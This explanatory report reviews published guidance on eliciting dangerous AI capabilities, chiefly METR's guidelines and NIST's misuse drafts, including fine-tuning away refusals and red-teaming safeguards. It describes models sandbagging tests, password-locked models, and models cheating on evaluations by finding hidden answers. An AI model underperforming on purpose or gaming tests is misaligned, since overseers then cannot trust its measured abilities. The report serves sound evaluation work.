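# Published Guidelines for Eliciting AI Capabilities from Independent Evaluators and Government Testing Institutes

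## What capability elicitation is and who publishes guidance on it

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show the abilities it has. It starts after training ends and ranges from rewording a question to training the model a little further on chosen examples. Companies and governments rely on it when testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

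In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published guidance on how to elicit capabilities adequately, and several government institutes have since done the same. All of the guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. The publishers disagree about what a test should measure, how hard the tester must try to elicit a capability, and whether the tester may correct a final score.

### Why a score depends on the tester

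Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can break into a small, deliberately vulnerable web server and read a secret file on it. The evaluator starts with a prompt that only gives the server's address and asks for the file. The model fails because it has no way to reach the server, though it writes a competent account of how an attacker might do this.

For the second run, the evaluator gives the model a command line so that it can run programs and read their output. A model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result before choosing the next is called an agent. The agent scans the server and finds a login page, but the run stops when it reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The evaluator raises the limit, but the third run also fails. The evaluator then reads the transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs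 and actions, and finds that their own description of a password-testing tool lists the options in the wrong order, so every command the agent sent to the tool returned an error. The evaluator corrects the description, and the agent gets the file on the fourth run.

All four runs used the same model. An evaluator who stopped after the first would have accurately reported a score of zero, and a reader could easily have mistaken that for a finding about the model.

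The example is invented, but failures like these are common. METR's (2024) guidelines for capability elicitation list common bugs such as incorrect information about a tool's syntax and token limits that end a run too early. They also list models describing a task instead of doing it. METR calls these cases "spurious failures", meaning failed runs whose cause an evaluator can easily fix and which are weak evidence about the model's underlying ability.

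The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation showed and what the model could do with more or better elicitation. The gap on the server task was plainly large after the first run and smaller after the fourth, but the evaluator cannot directly measure what remains. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure proves only that it did not do so under the methods tried so far. METR concedes that another team with a hundred different strategies might find a large improvement within a week. So a claim that a model *cannot* do something always rests partly on a judgement about how good the elicitation was, and the published guidance is meant to help evaluators make that judgement.

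### The methods, from cheap to demanding

The easiest method is to change the prompt, which anyone with ordinary access to the model can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recommends prompts that tell the model to plan first or to split the task into steps. A prompt can also supply facts that the model lacks, such as today's date or how much of its token allowance is left.

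Tools such as a command line, a code interpreter or a web browser take more work to set up. The evaluator has to connect them to the agent and run them somewhere safe, normally a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting other computers.

Repeated attempts take little extra skill, but each one adds to the computing bill. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that opens the server one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. The formula applies to a single task and gives misleading results when p is an average over many tasks. For example, a model that succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half also averages 10%, but ten attempts at each task would solve only about 45% of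 them.

Whether pass@k is the right measure depends on whether the person using the model can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone attacking a server knows at once, but someone following a laboratory procedure written by a model may not, and ten procedures of which only one is correct could be of little use to them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on how AI companies should run such tests, therefore recommends counting many attempts only where that is realistic for the threat. For other threats, it suggests weaker techniques such as best-of-n, in which one of several answers is chosen before scoring.

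Letting a model work longer on a task can help as much as letting it try again. Evaluators call the performance gain from extra tokens, time or attempts "inference scaling". AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual compute limits changed both the measured capability of agents and how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

A scaffold is software that lets a model act as an agent by running it in a loop, giving it tools and managing its memory. The evaluator in the example needed a simple one to pass the model's commands to the server and return the output. More elaborate scaffolds have several copies of a model criticise one another's plans, or condense the record of a task when it gets too long for the model to take in. Building these takes skilled engineering, and the best ones are often private. METR published some baseline agents with its guidelines and said it expected AI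 developers to have significantly better ones. An outside evaluator may therefore be testing a model with a weaker scaffold than its developer has.

Fine-tuning requires the most access. It means training an existing model further on chosen examples or tasks, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that store the results of training. An evaluator needs suitable data and either the weights themselves or a service through which the developer lets outsiders train the model. Evaluators often use fine-tuning to remove refusals. Most commercial models decline requests that look harmful, so the agent in the example might have refused to attack the server even if it had the skill to do so. METR expects that a small amount of fine-tuning will usually remove this obstacle. Alternatively, the developer can supply a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. *Model evals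 for dangerous capabilities* treats this as the minimum that companies should offer outside testers.

How many of these methods an evaluator should use depends partly on the threat actors the test is meant to guard against, meaning the people or groups that might misuse the model. Evaluators describe these actors by skill, money, time and access. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing they can pay for. For example, an amateur with a subscription can keep rewriting prompts, but a state agency that has stolen the weights can also fine-tune the model.

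### Underestimates and overestimates

An evaluator who elicits too little will underestimate the model, and a company or government may then release or approve something more dangerous than it believes. AISI calls avoiding this a key priority, and it cites research that equates the gain from elicitation with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even a sound estimate can later prove too low. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI noted that outside research, such as a new agent framework, may let users draw new capabilities from a model already on the market. One remedy is to add a safety margin to the measured capability or risk, to account for improvements the evaluator did not achieve. For instance, if a model can break into servers that take a human expert two hours, the evaluator might plan as though it could break into servers that take four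 hours.

A low score may also result from sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below real ability on a test, whether the model does so itself or someone trained it to. METR raises the second case, in which outside evaluators may suspect that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation while keeping most of the relevant skill. Researchers can test whether an elicitation method would uncover a hidden ability by building a password-locked model, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret string. They then run the method without the password, and it passes if the model still scores at its full ability. METR suggests this check but does not require it.

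Evaluators can overestimate capabilities in several ways, including by overfitting the elicitation to particular tasks. Suppose the evaluator, after reading the transcripts, adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to try the login page first. The agent now succeeds more often on this server, but the line is useless or harmful on the next one. Correcting the tool description is different because it would help on any task that used the tool. The standard protection against overfitting is to improve the elicitation on a development set and keep a separate held-out test set for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), counts failure to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

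A model can also score well without having the ability being tested. It may have seen the solutions in training, or a bug in the scoring program may accept a wrong answer. It may also cheat, for example by finding a file of answers left in the test environment. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Overestimating an ability is often safer than underestimating it, but it may lead a developer to restrict a model for an ability it lacks, and it makes comparisons between models unreliable.

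Reducing the risk of one error tends to increase the risk of the other. Each extra round of adjustment makes it less likely that the evaluator has missed something, but more likely that the result fits only the tasks at hand. In *Resources*, an overview of its evaluation materials, METR warns that its own method may underestimate a model whose fixable weaknesses never show up as distinct failures. The method may also overestimate a model if the evaluator dismisses real failures as spurious.

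### Who publishes the guidance

The institutions' frequent name changes can cause confusion. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. It tests advanced models for the British government, often before release.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change is one of vocabulary, since the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'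 means for the Pentagon*). NIST describes the body on its CAISSI page as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

Both institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. In December 2025, the UK government announced the network's current name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* and became its coordinator.

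Between them, METR and these bodies have issued five main documents:

- March 2024: METR's guidelines for capability elicitation. METR wrote them for AI developers and evaluators, with models that act autonomously in mind, and released them as part of a "beta" collection. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month.
- July 2024 and January 2025: NIST AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful general-purpose models. NIST released the first draft on 26 July 2024. The second followed on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) names model developers as the main audience.
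- July 2025: AISI's structured protocol. The institute's Science of Evaluations team drew it up for AISI's own researchers and then published it, with a checklist, for others who test models. The post carries no date, but AISI's blog lists it between entries of 10 and 17 July.
- January 2026: NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs and scores a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced the first public draft on 30 January. It is for technical staff at organisations that develop AI systems, deploy them or test them as third parties.
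- July 2026: the international network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for third-party evaluators. AISI announced it on 23 July, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), after a meeting of the network in Seoul.

None of this guidance is binding. NIST calls its guidelines voluntary, METR offers its own as an example, AISI's protocol describes its own practice, which others may copy, and the network cannot enforce its advice.

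Each document's intended audience matters when the documents disagree. A developer holds the weights and can fine-tune the model freely, so a requirement that takes a developer a week of work may be impossible for an outside tester to meet. NIST AI 800-2 also uses a different term, "performance optimisation", for what the other publishers call capability elicitation.

The five documents are also not independent of one another. The international network based its advice on NIST AI 800-2 and refers readers to AISI's protocol for detail. Agreement among the publishers is therefore weaker evidence than five separate endorsements, and METR described its own recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The network's advice does not cover evaluations of agents, so an evaluator with a task like the server break-in has to use NIST AI 800-2 or METR's protocol of March 2024.

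NIST added to the American series on 24 November 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a request for comments on a draft about uplift, which is how much a model improves what its users can do. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

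## METR's guidelines: repair the easy failures and leave the hard ones

An evaluator with a few weeks to test a model wants to know what the model could do after someone else has worked on it for much longer. METR proposes that the evaluator do a reasonable amount of elicitation, run the final test, and then work out why each failed run failed. The evaluator repairs a run if a little more work would clearly have removed the cause, and otherwise leaves it as a failure. The corrected score should show what a moderate amount of further elicitation could reach, without the evaluator having to do all of it.

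Although METR wrote the procedure with autonomous agents in mind, it believes that the same steps would in principle suit tests of other abilities.

### Why METR does not test the model as it stands

METR argues against testing only the model a developer plans to release, even if the developer considers that fair. One reason is that someone might modify the model afterwards. Employees with access could fine-tune it, and so could someone else if the developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them. A score for the unmodified model would then understate the risk.

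Keeping the weights secure removes that worry, but users of a popular model will still try a great many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they might achieve. METR also thinks that active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to rig a model to fail the evaluation.

Elicitation gives only partial protection against such cheating, as METR concedes in the example evaluation protocol it published with the guidelines. A developer who wants a low score usually does not need to see the tasks, because a model trained as a helpful assistant does badly on long autonomous tasks until somebody elicits it properly. In Filan's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's co-founder described sandbagging as almost the default. Barnes meant that models give up on tasks they could do or ask questions of an absent user, and did not suspect the models of the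 time of plotting. Good elicitation removes most of these failures.

But a developer could take a model that is already good at autonomous work and train it to fail the test tasks in particular. METR accepts that elicitation would not undo this, because the evaluator tries to improve the model on tasks in general and avoids tailoring it to the test. Secret test tasks would help, since developers cannot train a model to fail tasks they have never seen, but METR considered them a fairly low priority in 2024.

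### Basic elicitation

METR asks evaluators to start by fine-tuning the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses tools and acts competently as an agent, and ideally to do as much elicitation as possible. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing before it acts (chain-of-thought reasoning), run commands and read their output, and continue a long task when the record outgrows the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. METR expects developers to go well beyond this minimum, for instance by improving web browsing or spending more computation on choosing each action.

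At this stage, the evaluator can quickly check the agent by comparing it with previous-generation models. If the newer model is noticeably worse at following instructions or keeping to a tool's format, the evaluator has more elicitation to do.

Evaluators often have several fine-tuned versions of a model and several scaffolds to run them in. METR wants the score of the best one. The evaluator can run many versions and report the highest score, or run only a few and explain why those should do best, perhaps because they led on a relevant benchmark. Without this rule, an evaluator who preferred a low score could test a weak version.

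METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model before its release in 2023. Barnes told Filan that the team compensated by manually correcting faults that it expected training or better software to remove. For example, GPT-4 struggled with web pages, so a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons at the model's request. Barnes conceded that this was not very rigorous and said that the rigorous method is to elicit on a development set and test whether the gains transfer. METR's 2024 guidelines still allow manual corrections but set rules for them.

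Barnes had another reason for correcting faults, which is that one fault can hide other obstacles. If an agent fails every task for the same trivial reason, the evaluator learns nothing about what would have stopped it next. Once that fault is corrected, the agent either finishes the task or runs into a new obstacle. GPT-4 kept running into new obstacles, which made METR more confident that the model was far from being able to do anything dangerous.

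### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

The rest of the procedure depends on sorting failures into three types. METR counts a failure as spurious if it expects that a bug fix, a little scaffolding work or a small amount of training data would remove it, and that the same fix would work on practically every other task. Such failures reveal little about the model's underlying ability. METR's examples include agent code that accidentally cuts off part of the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. An agent may also claim that it cannot use the internet when it can, or wait for approval that nobody will give.

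METR always treats a failure as spurious if a bug caused it, such as a crash, a scoring error, or a website blocking the agent because it looks like a bot. It also treats a gap in the model's knowledge as spurious if the evaluator could fill it by adding the same text, such as a note on how the tools work, to every task's prompt. If each task would need its own hint, METR treats the gap as real.

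A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, lose track of its goal, or struggle to use information from earlier in the task. The name is slightly misleading, because METR also includes failures that a sophisticated scaffold would prevent, if building or finding that scaffold would take a lot of labour. These are failures of elicitation, but METR leaves them uncorrected because it is estimating what moderate effort could achieve.

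Tradeoffs fall between the easy failures and the hard ones. The evaluator can easily fix a tradeoff on any one task, but the fix may do harm on others. One of METR's examples is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause careless mistakes elsewhere. An agent may also write progress summaries that are too short to be useful, but asking for longer ones may make it run out of context.

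METR offers three tests for deciding whether a flaw in the agent's behaviour is spurious:

- An attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot the mistake and correct it.
- GPT-4 could learn to identify examples of it with high accuracy.
- The mistake recurs, and mostly in the same direction.

If an agent always underestimates how hard its tasks are, a sentence in the prompt or a little training can correct the bias. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, no single correction will help, and the agent may simply be bad at judging difficulty. METR applies the same reasoning to token budgets, counting unsystematic errors in estimating how many tokens an approach will use as real failures.

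Barnes gave Filan an example of a judgement like this that proved correct. Early versions of GPT-4 often referred to text that was not in their input. METR reasoned that the model's internal processing must differ between summarising a passage and inventing one, so training should be able to remove the fault. The team therefore corrected it whenever it appeared. METR was less sure about mistakes that a model could avoid only if its confidence in its own knowledge were well calibrated. Barnes said that by the time of the interview, newer models had mostly stopped referring to missing text. This is a single success, reported by METR itself, but it shows that evaluators can sometimes predict which faults will disappear.

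Other failures are harder to classify. METR says to treat a browsing tool's failure to show part of one web page as a weakness of the agent, even though it looks like a bug and bugs count as spurious failures. The fix may be extra code for that one page, which wouldn't help with any other task.

### When to stop, and what to do with the final runs

The evaluator now runs the agent on the development set and identifies the most important causes of failure. Spurious failures should be fixed, or patched by correcting the agent's mistake by hand and letting it continue. For tradeoffs and real failures, the evaluator tries further training or a better scaffold. METR suggests collecting the training examples from a third set of tasks, so that the development set can still reveal overfitting.

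The evaluator repeats this until they have fixed or patched every spurious failure and have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types then appear. Without the second option, an evaluator testing a weak model could go on finding new obstacles indefinitely.

METR does not explain why it chose five. It also uses "addressed" loosely. A good-faith attempt to remove a real failure counts even if it did not work, so two teams could both follow the rule and stop at quite different points.

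After the final test, the evaluator identifies the cause of every failure. For a spurious failure, they can fix the problem and run the task again, patch the mistake and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They patch a tradeoff only if they chose to patch it during development. If they chose instead to fix it by training or scaffolding, any remaining cases count as failures.

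Evaluators normally leave real failures uncorrected. However, METR's detailed steps let the evaluator decide during development to patch a particular real failure, both there and on the test set. This can only raise the score, so it makes the estimate more cautious from a safety point of view, but it also makes the result less representative of what the agent did unaided.

An outside reviewer can check the sorting by reading the transcripts. Each run the evaluator counts as failed needs a short account of what went wrong, and the reviewer looks for an acceptable reason the failure remains. The failure may be real or a tradeoff, it may never have appeared on the development set, or it may fall outside the five biggest causes. The evaluator may also have tried to fix it on the development set without success, or found a fix that worked there but did not carry over.

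### An example with 50 runs

Suppose an evaluator has finished with the development set and runs an agent 50 times on the test set, five times on each of ten break-in tasks. The agent succeeds in 20 runs, and the evaluator reads the transcripts of the other 30.

Twelve of the failures are spurious. In some of these the model refused to attack the server, and in others a wrongly set time limit ended the run. Six are tradeoffs, in which the agent checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens. The last 12 are real failures, in which the agent misunderstood how the server encrypts its passwords. Nothing the evaluator tried on the development set had fixed that kind of mistake.

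| What the evaluator repairs | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Spurious failures | 32 of 50 | 64% |
| Spurious failures and tradeoffs | 38 of 50 | 76% |

METR's rules allow either of the last two scores, but the evaluator must choose between them before the final test, when deciding how to handle tradeoffs. Choosing afterwards would let the evaluator pick the more convenient number. The 40% is still useful as a record of what the agent did without help. METR's method produces a forecast, and readers of the 64% figure need to know that 12 of the 32 successes are repairs.

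The result also depends heavily on how the evaluator labels the failures. Relabeling one failure changes the score by two percentage points, so if a colleague judged four of the 12 real failures to be spurious, the 64% would become 72%. The table also assumes that every repaired run ends in success. An agent that no longer refuses to attack the server may still misunderstand the encryption, which the evaluator would discover only by running the task again. METR allows evaluators either to rerun the task or to count the repaired run as a success, although the two methods could give quite different scores. The publishers disagree about whether evaluators should correct final results at all.

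### Checks for mistakes and gaming

METR then asks the evaluator to look for signs that something has gone wrong, such as very uneven results on one task. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale, the instructions may have two plausible readings, the software may be crashing, or the agent may sometimes make a lucky guess.

Success should also be close to certain on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest that the agent can pass by guessing. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have overfitted it to the development tasks. METR recommends testing a version less closely fitted to those tasks to find out whether the fitting has lowered the test score.

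Some of the checks concern the evaluator. Excluding or repeating runs because of spurious failures should never lower the total score, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. METR is also wary of evaluators who dismiss successes. It recommends changing and repeating a task because of a spurious success only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if a new human attempt shows that the task is much easier than the original attempt suggested.

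The rules for memorised answers are similarly strict. Evaluators drop a task and recalculate the weights of the others only if they have specific evidence, beyond a high score, that the model has seen the solution before. Examples include long verbatim quotations from an existing solution, or a good score from an agent that shows little understanding of the task.

METR's guidelines make it fairly easy to excuse a model's failure and hard to discount its success. This suits a safety test run by a company that wants to show its model is harmless. It would be much less suitable if the company wanted to advertise the model's skill, because every doubtful case would then count in the company's favour.

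This imbalance has become more of a problem as models have learned to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated so much that the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted those runs. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Its 2024 guidelines include only a few paragraphs on spurious successes, mostly about bugs, and don't discuss models that find the hidden answers by themselves.

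As a last check, the evaluator applies the whole procedure to a reference model whose abilities are already familiar, such as GPT-4. If the score is far from what experience with that model suggests, something is wrong with the procedure. METR planned to publish an expected score for this check after a full trial run, but the guidelines don't include one. The evaluator then writes a report on the failures and warning signs and declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

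### From a score to a decision

Elicitation is the first step of METR's example protocol, a wider procedure for deciding whether an autonomous model is dangerous. The evaluator elicits the model's capabilities on development tasks, runs the agent on test tasks, scores each run and combines the scores. METR suggests starting with its public tasks for the development set and its private tasks for the test set. It reduces the guidelines to the question of whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks.

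The protocol also sets a minimum budget of enough tokens to cost at least twice as much as paying a human to do the same task. METR admits that an agent could still be worrying if it cost much more than that, but in its experience the agents of 2024 made poor use of larger budgets.

To combine the scores, the evaluator groups tasks by how long they take a human. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, level 1 tasks of four to 16 minutes, and so on up to level 6, with each level four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages. If the total is L, the model's horizon in hours is

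H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on all the tasks at level 0, on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and on none at higher levels. These success rates add up to 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours.

Because the total is an exponent, modest improvements in elicitation can have a large effect on the horizon. Suppose that repairing spurious failures raises the success rate by 24 percentage points at each of two levels, the same gain as from 40% to 64% in the example above. The total rises by 0.48, and the horizon nearly doubles. This could change a decision, because METR suggested that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, which it defined as a risk of more than 0.1%. A model whose horizon was measured at 0.8 hours before the repairs would have a horizon of about 1.6 hours after them, above the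 one-hour threshold.

METR called the one-hour line very conservative, and leading models have long since passed it. By November 2025, METR had estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at two hours and 42 minutes, using a different formula and different tasks, and still judged the model low-risk.

The protocol uses the agent's average success rate over several runs rather than whether it succeeds at least once. METR explains that most of its tasks are routine steps that an agent would have to perform reliably, in sequence, to gather resources and resist being shut down. An agent that manages each step one time in ten would almost never get through dozens of them. Counting a single success would also give erratic results, which a developer could exploit by repeating the evaluation until it got the result it wanted. METR accepts that one success may be all that matters for something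 like building a biological weapon. In that case, it would probably give the agent ten times the budget and let it choose between many short attempts and one long one.

Chance can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. If a developer needs 95% confidence that its model is below the threshold, and the range of uncertainty includes the threshold, it should either rerun all the tasks until the range no longer does, with a statistical correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Before making a decision, the developer also adds a safety margin to the score for anything that might improve the model later, including further elicitation. METR published a separate study of how large that margin should be.

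### How far METR trusted its own method

METR's estimate of a month for a small, experienced team assumed the team was already set up. It also limited the whole evaluation to a month because that seemed a reasonable time for a developer to pause a release or a training run. It put the cost of each evaluation at under $2 million, or at most $20 million for ten a year, and worried that a much larger sum would strain the smaller leading companies. The first weakness METR lists for the method is that checking and correcting failures on the final test takes a lot of labour.

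If a developer's own team cannot greatly improve a model in a month, METR regards that as "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will do so without a large effort. But the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick. Better agent software may also make improvements that are laborious now easy next year. And a team that fixes only visible mistakes may overlook a technique that makes the model reason slightly better at every step.

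METR drew the three types of failure from its experience of working with models. When it published the guidelines, it had not tested whether the types are natural groups or whether they respond to elicitation as it expected. It also had not carried out a full evaluation by this method.

Five months later, in August 2024, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. Annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR judged 78 of these mistakes to be spurious, 68 real and only six tradeoffs. This suggests that the difficult choice about how to treat tradeoffs matters little compared with how evaluators separate spurious failures from real ones. METR also sorted the mistakes into 17 kinds by subject. The five most common accounted for about 74% of the failures, so an evaluator who addressed only those five would have covered most of them.

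METR then tried to repair ten of the failed runs, in each of which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. The researchers went back to that point, had the model produce several alternative actions, and continued with the first one that did not contain the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens. METR's guidelines list repetitive behaviour as a spurious failure, so an evaluator following them would have repaired those three runs again.

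METR chose these ten runs because they looked easy to repair, and ten is too few to give a reliable rate, but the results show how much the method of repair matters. If the evaluator in the 50-run example repaired the 12 spurious failures and only four in ten succeeded, the score would be about 50%, compared with 64% if the evaluator counted all 12 as successes.

In the same experiment, METR ran a small test of whether a language model can recognise spurious failures. It showed GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4o, 20 of these unsupported conclusions, and GPT-4 Turbo identified all of them. METR did not report how often GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged sound conclusions, which an evaluator would need to know before relying on a model to sort failures.

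### Whether METR has revised the guidelines

METR seems never to have revised its guidelines. It released the collection as version 0.1 and hoped to improve it in numbered versions. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026, contains no new edition, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the original release. METR's research page still includes the 2024 guidelines.

METR's practice has changed more than its guidance. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR left spurious failures in the main result and only checked how much the estimate would change without seven faulty tasks. It called this check "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in runs that failed. Its current advice, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers questions that a capability score cannot settle, such as whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm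 without anyone catching them.

In September 2024, METR also sent the US AI Safety Institute comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1. Among other things, it suggested that the institute say more about capability elicitation.

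## NIST's draft guidance on misuse: compare the tester's effort with the attacker's

METR's guidelines estimate what another competent team could get from a model with a moderate amount of extra work. NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. draft guidance on misuse, instead compares the evaluator's effort with that of a realistic attacker. If an improvement would take months of skilled engineering, METR counts the missing ability as a real failure and does not correct for it. An evaluator using the NIST draft must consider whether a hostile government would put in those months of work.

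The latest text is the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It covers deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to public safety. These models are covered even if their developers have added safeguards.

Most of the draft's advice on elicitation comes under the fourth of its seven objectives, measuring the risk of misuse. Practice 4.1 covers tests of what the model can do, and Practice 4.2 covers tests of whether an attacker could get past the safeguards.

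### Describing the attacker

Before training a model, the developer draws up threat profiles. Each profile identifies an attacker, the malicious tasks the model might help with, how the attacker would use the model, and how that use could cause harm. The same ability can appear in several profiles because, for example, a criminal group and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

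The institute's appendix on chemical and biological misuse separates states from other actors, such as an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess each attacker's scientific skill, time, access to materials, and ability to obtain and use AI models. This ability includes skill at elicitation, such as building tools for a model or fine-tuning it on private data.

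The appendix on cyber misuse groups attackers by motivation and sophistication, and suggests considering how reliable the model would have to be. Someone probing a web application can try many inputs, while someone using an exploit against a closely monitored network may need it to work the first time. Scoring the model on the best of many attempts would suit the first case but exaggerate the danger in the second.

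The institute admits that imitating attackers is difficult. A developer may lack the attackers' time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and a realistic imitation could itself be dangerous or unethical. Any mistake in the attacker profile carries over into the comparison of effort. For example, a developer that overlooks a well-funded attacker will overestimate how adequate its own elicitation is.

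### Practice 4.1: maximise performance and allow for the shortfall

Practice 4.1 has eight recommendations. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to test throughout development and consult experts on whether the tasks are realistic. Developers should also keep test material out of the training data and compare results with experience of similar models already in use. They can start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the first results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. This saves money, but it makes good elicitation important from the start, because if a poorly elicited model does badly on the cheap tests, developers may never run the more expensive ones.

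Recommendation 4 is to "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" by adjusting prompts and scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means. No evaluator can fully do this, because there is always another prompt to try. Under Recommendation 5, if an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for the difference when they interpret the results.

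Recommendation 5 compares what each side puts in, such as labour and money, whereas the elicitation gap is a difference in what the model achieves. Suppose three evaluators spend four weeks on the agent that breaks into servers, and a criminal group could assign six people to it for six months. The evaluators have put in 12 person-weeks and the criminals could put in about 156, or 13 times as much, but the criminals would not necessarily break into 13 times as many servers. Their extra work might achieve nothing, or it might produce one scaffold that solves most of the tasks. To correct their results for the difference in effort, the evaluators would need to know how performance rises with effort.

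The evaluators may also have more resources than the attacker. A company that fine-tunes a model with the help of specialists has done more than an amateur with a subscription could. If the model still fails, the amateur would probably fail too. But the company learns little from a success about what the amateur could do, and would learn more by testing the model with prompts alone.

The draft is not entirely consistent about such cases. Recommendation 4 calls for the highest performance the evaluator can get, but the cyber appendix says the purpose of elicitation is to make the test comparable to an attacker's use of the model. An evaluator can do both by testing the strongest version and then repeating the test with the methods each attacker could use. However, the weaker result may soon be out of date. The institute notes that attackers may keep learning how to misuse and augment a model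 after its release, and an amateur can download a scaffold that experts have published.

### Practice 4.2: give the red team a fair chance

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. Under Practice 4.2, the team tests whether it can misuse the model despite safeguards such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of user accounts.

A capability test measures what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do, so it needs a different setup from red teaming. A model might know how to break into a server but refuse every request to do so. Its capability score should be high even if the red team never gets it to comply. An evaluator who left the refusals in place would report a low score, which would become badly misleading once somebody found a way around them.

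The opposite mistake is to credit the safeguards when the model lacks the ability. The institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. If the red team fails in all three cases, the reason may be the model's lack of ability rather than the safeguards.

A red team can also fail because it is weaker than the attacker it represents. Recommendation 4 under this practice is to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. The developer should give the team adequate resources where possible and consider compensating for any remaining disadvantage. It can give the team extra access to the model or make the task easier, for example by dividing it into parts.

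Several other recommendations remove obstacles that would not hold back a real attacker. The developer should:

- choose team members for their ability to succeed, considering their expertise, independence and freedom from conflicting incentives;
- set a clear goal and a measure of success, with incentives to achieve it;
- tell the team at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn;
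- consider waiving the terms of service and the team's legal liability.

Suppose a developer can give its red team only two weeks, while the attacker in the threat profile has a year. The developer might compensate by showing the team how its filters work. If the team still fails, the developer has better evidence that the filters would hold. If the team succeeds, the attacker may or may not have been able to do the same without that information. The developer can then reduce the team's access step by step to find the minimum level at which it succeeds, as NIST's draft also recommends. But nobody knows how many months of an attacker's time the information makes up for, so the developer cannot tell whether it has compensated too much or too little.

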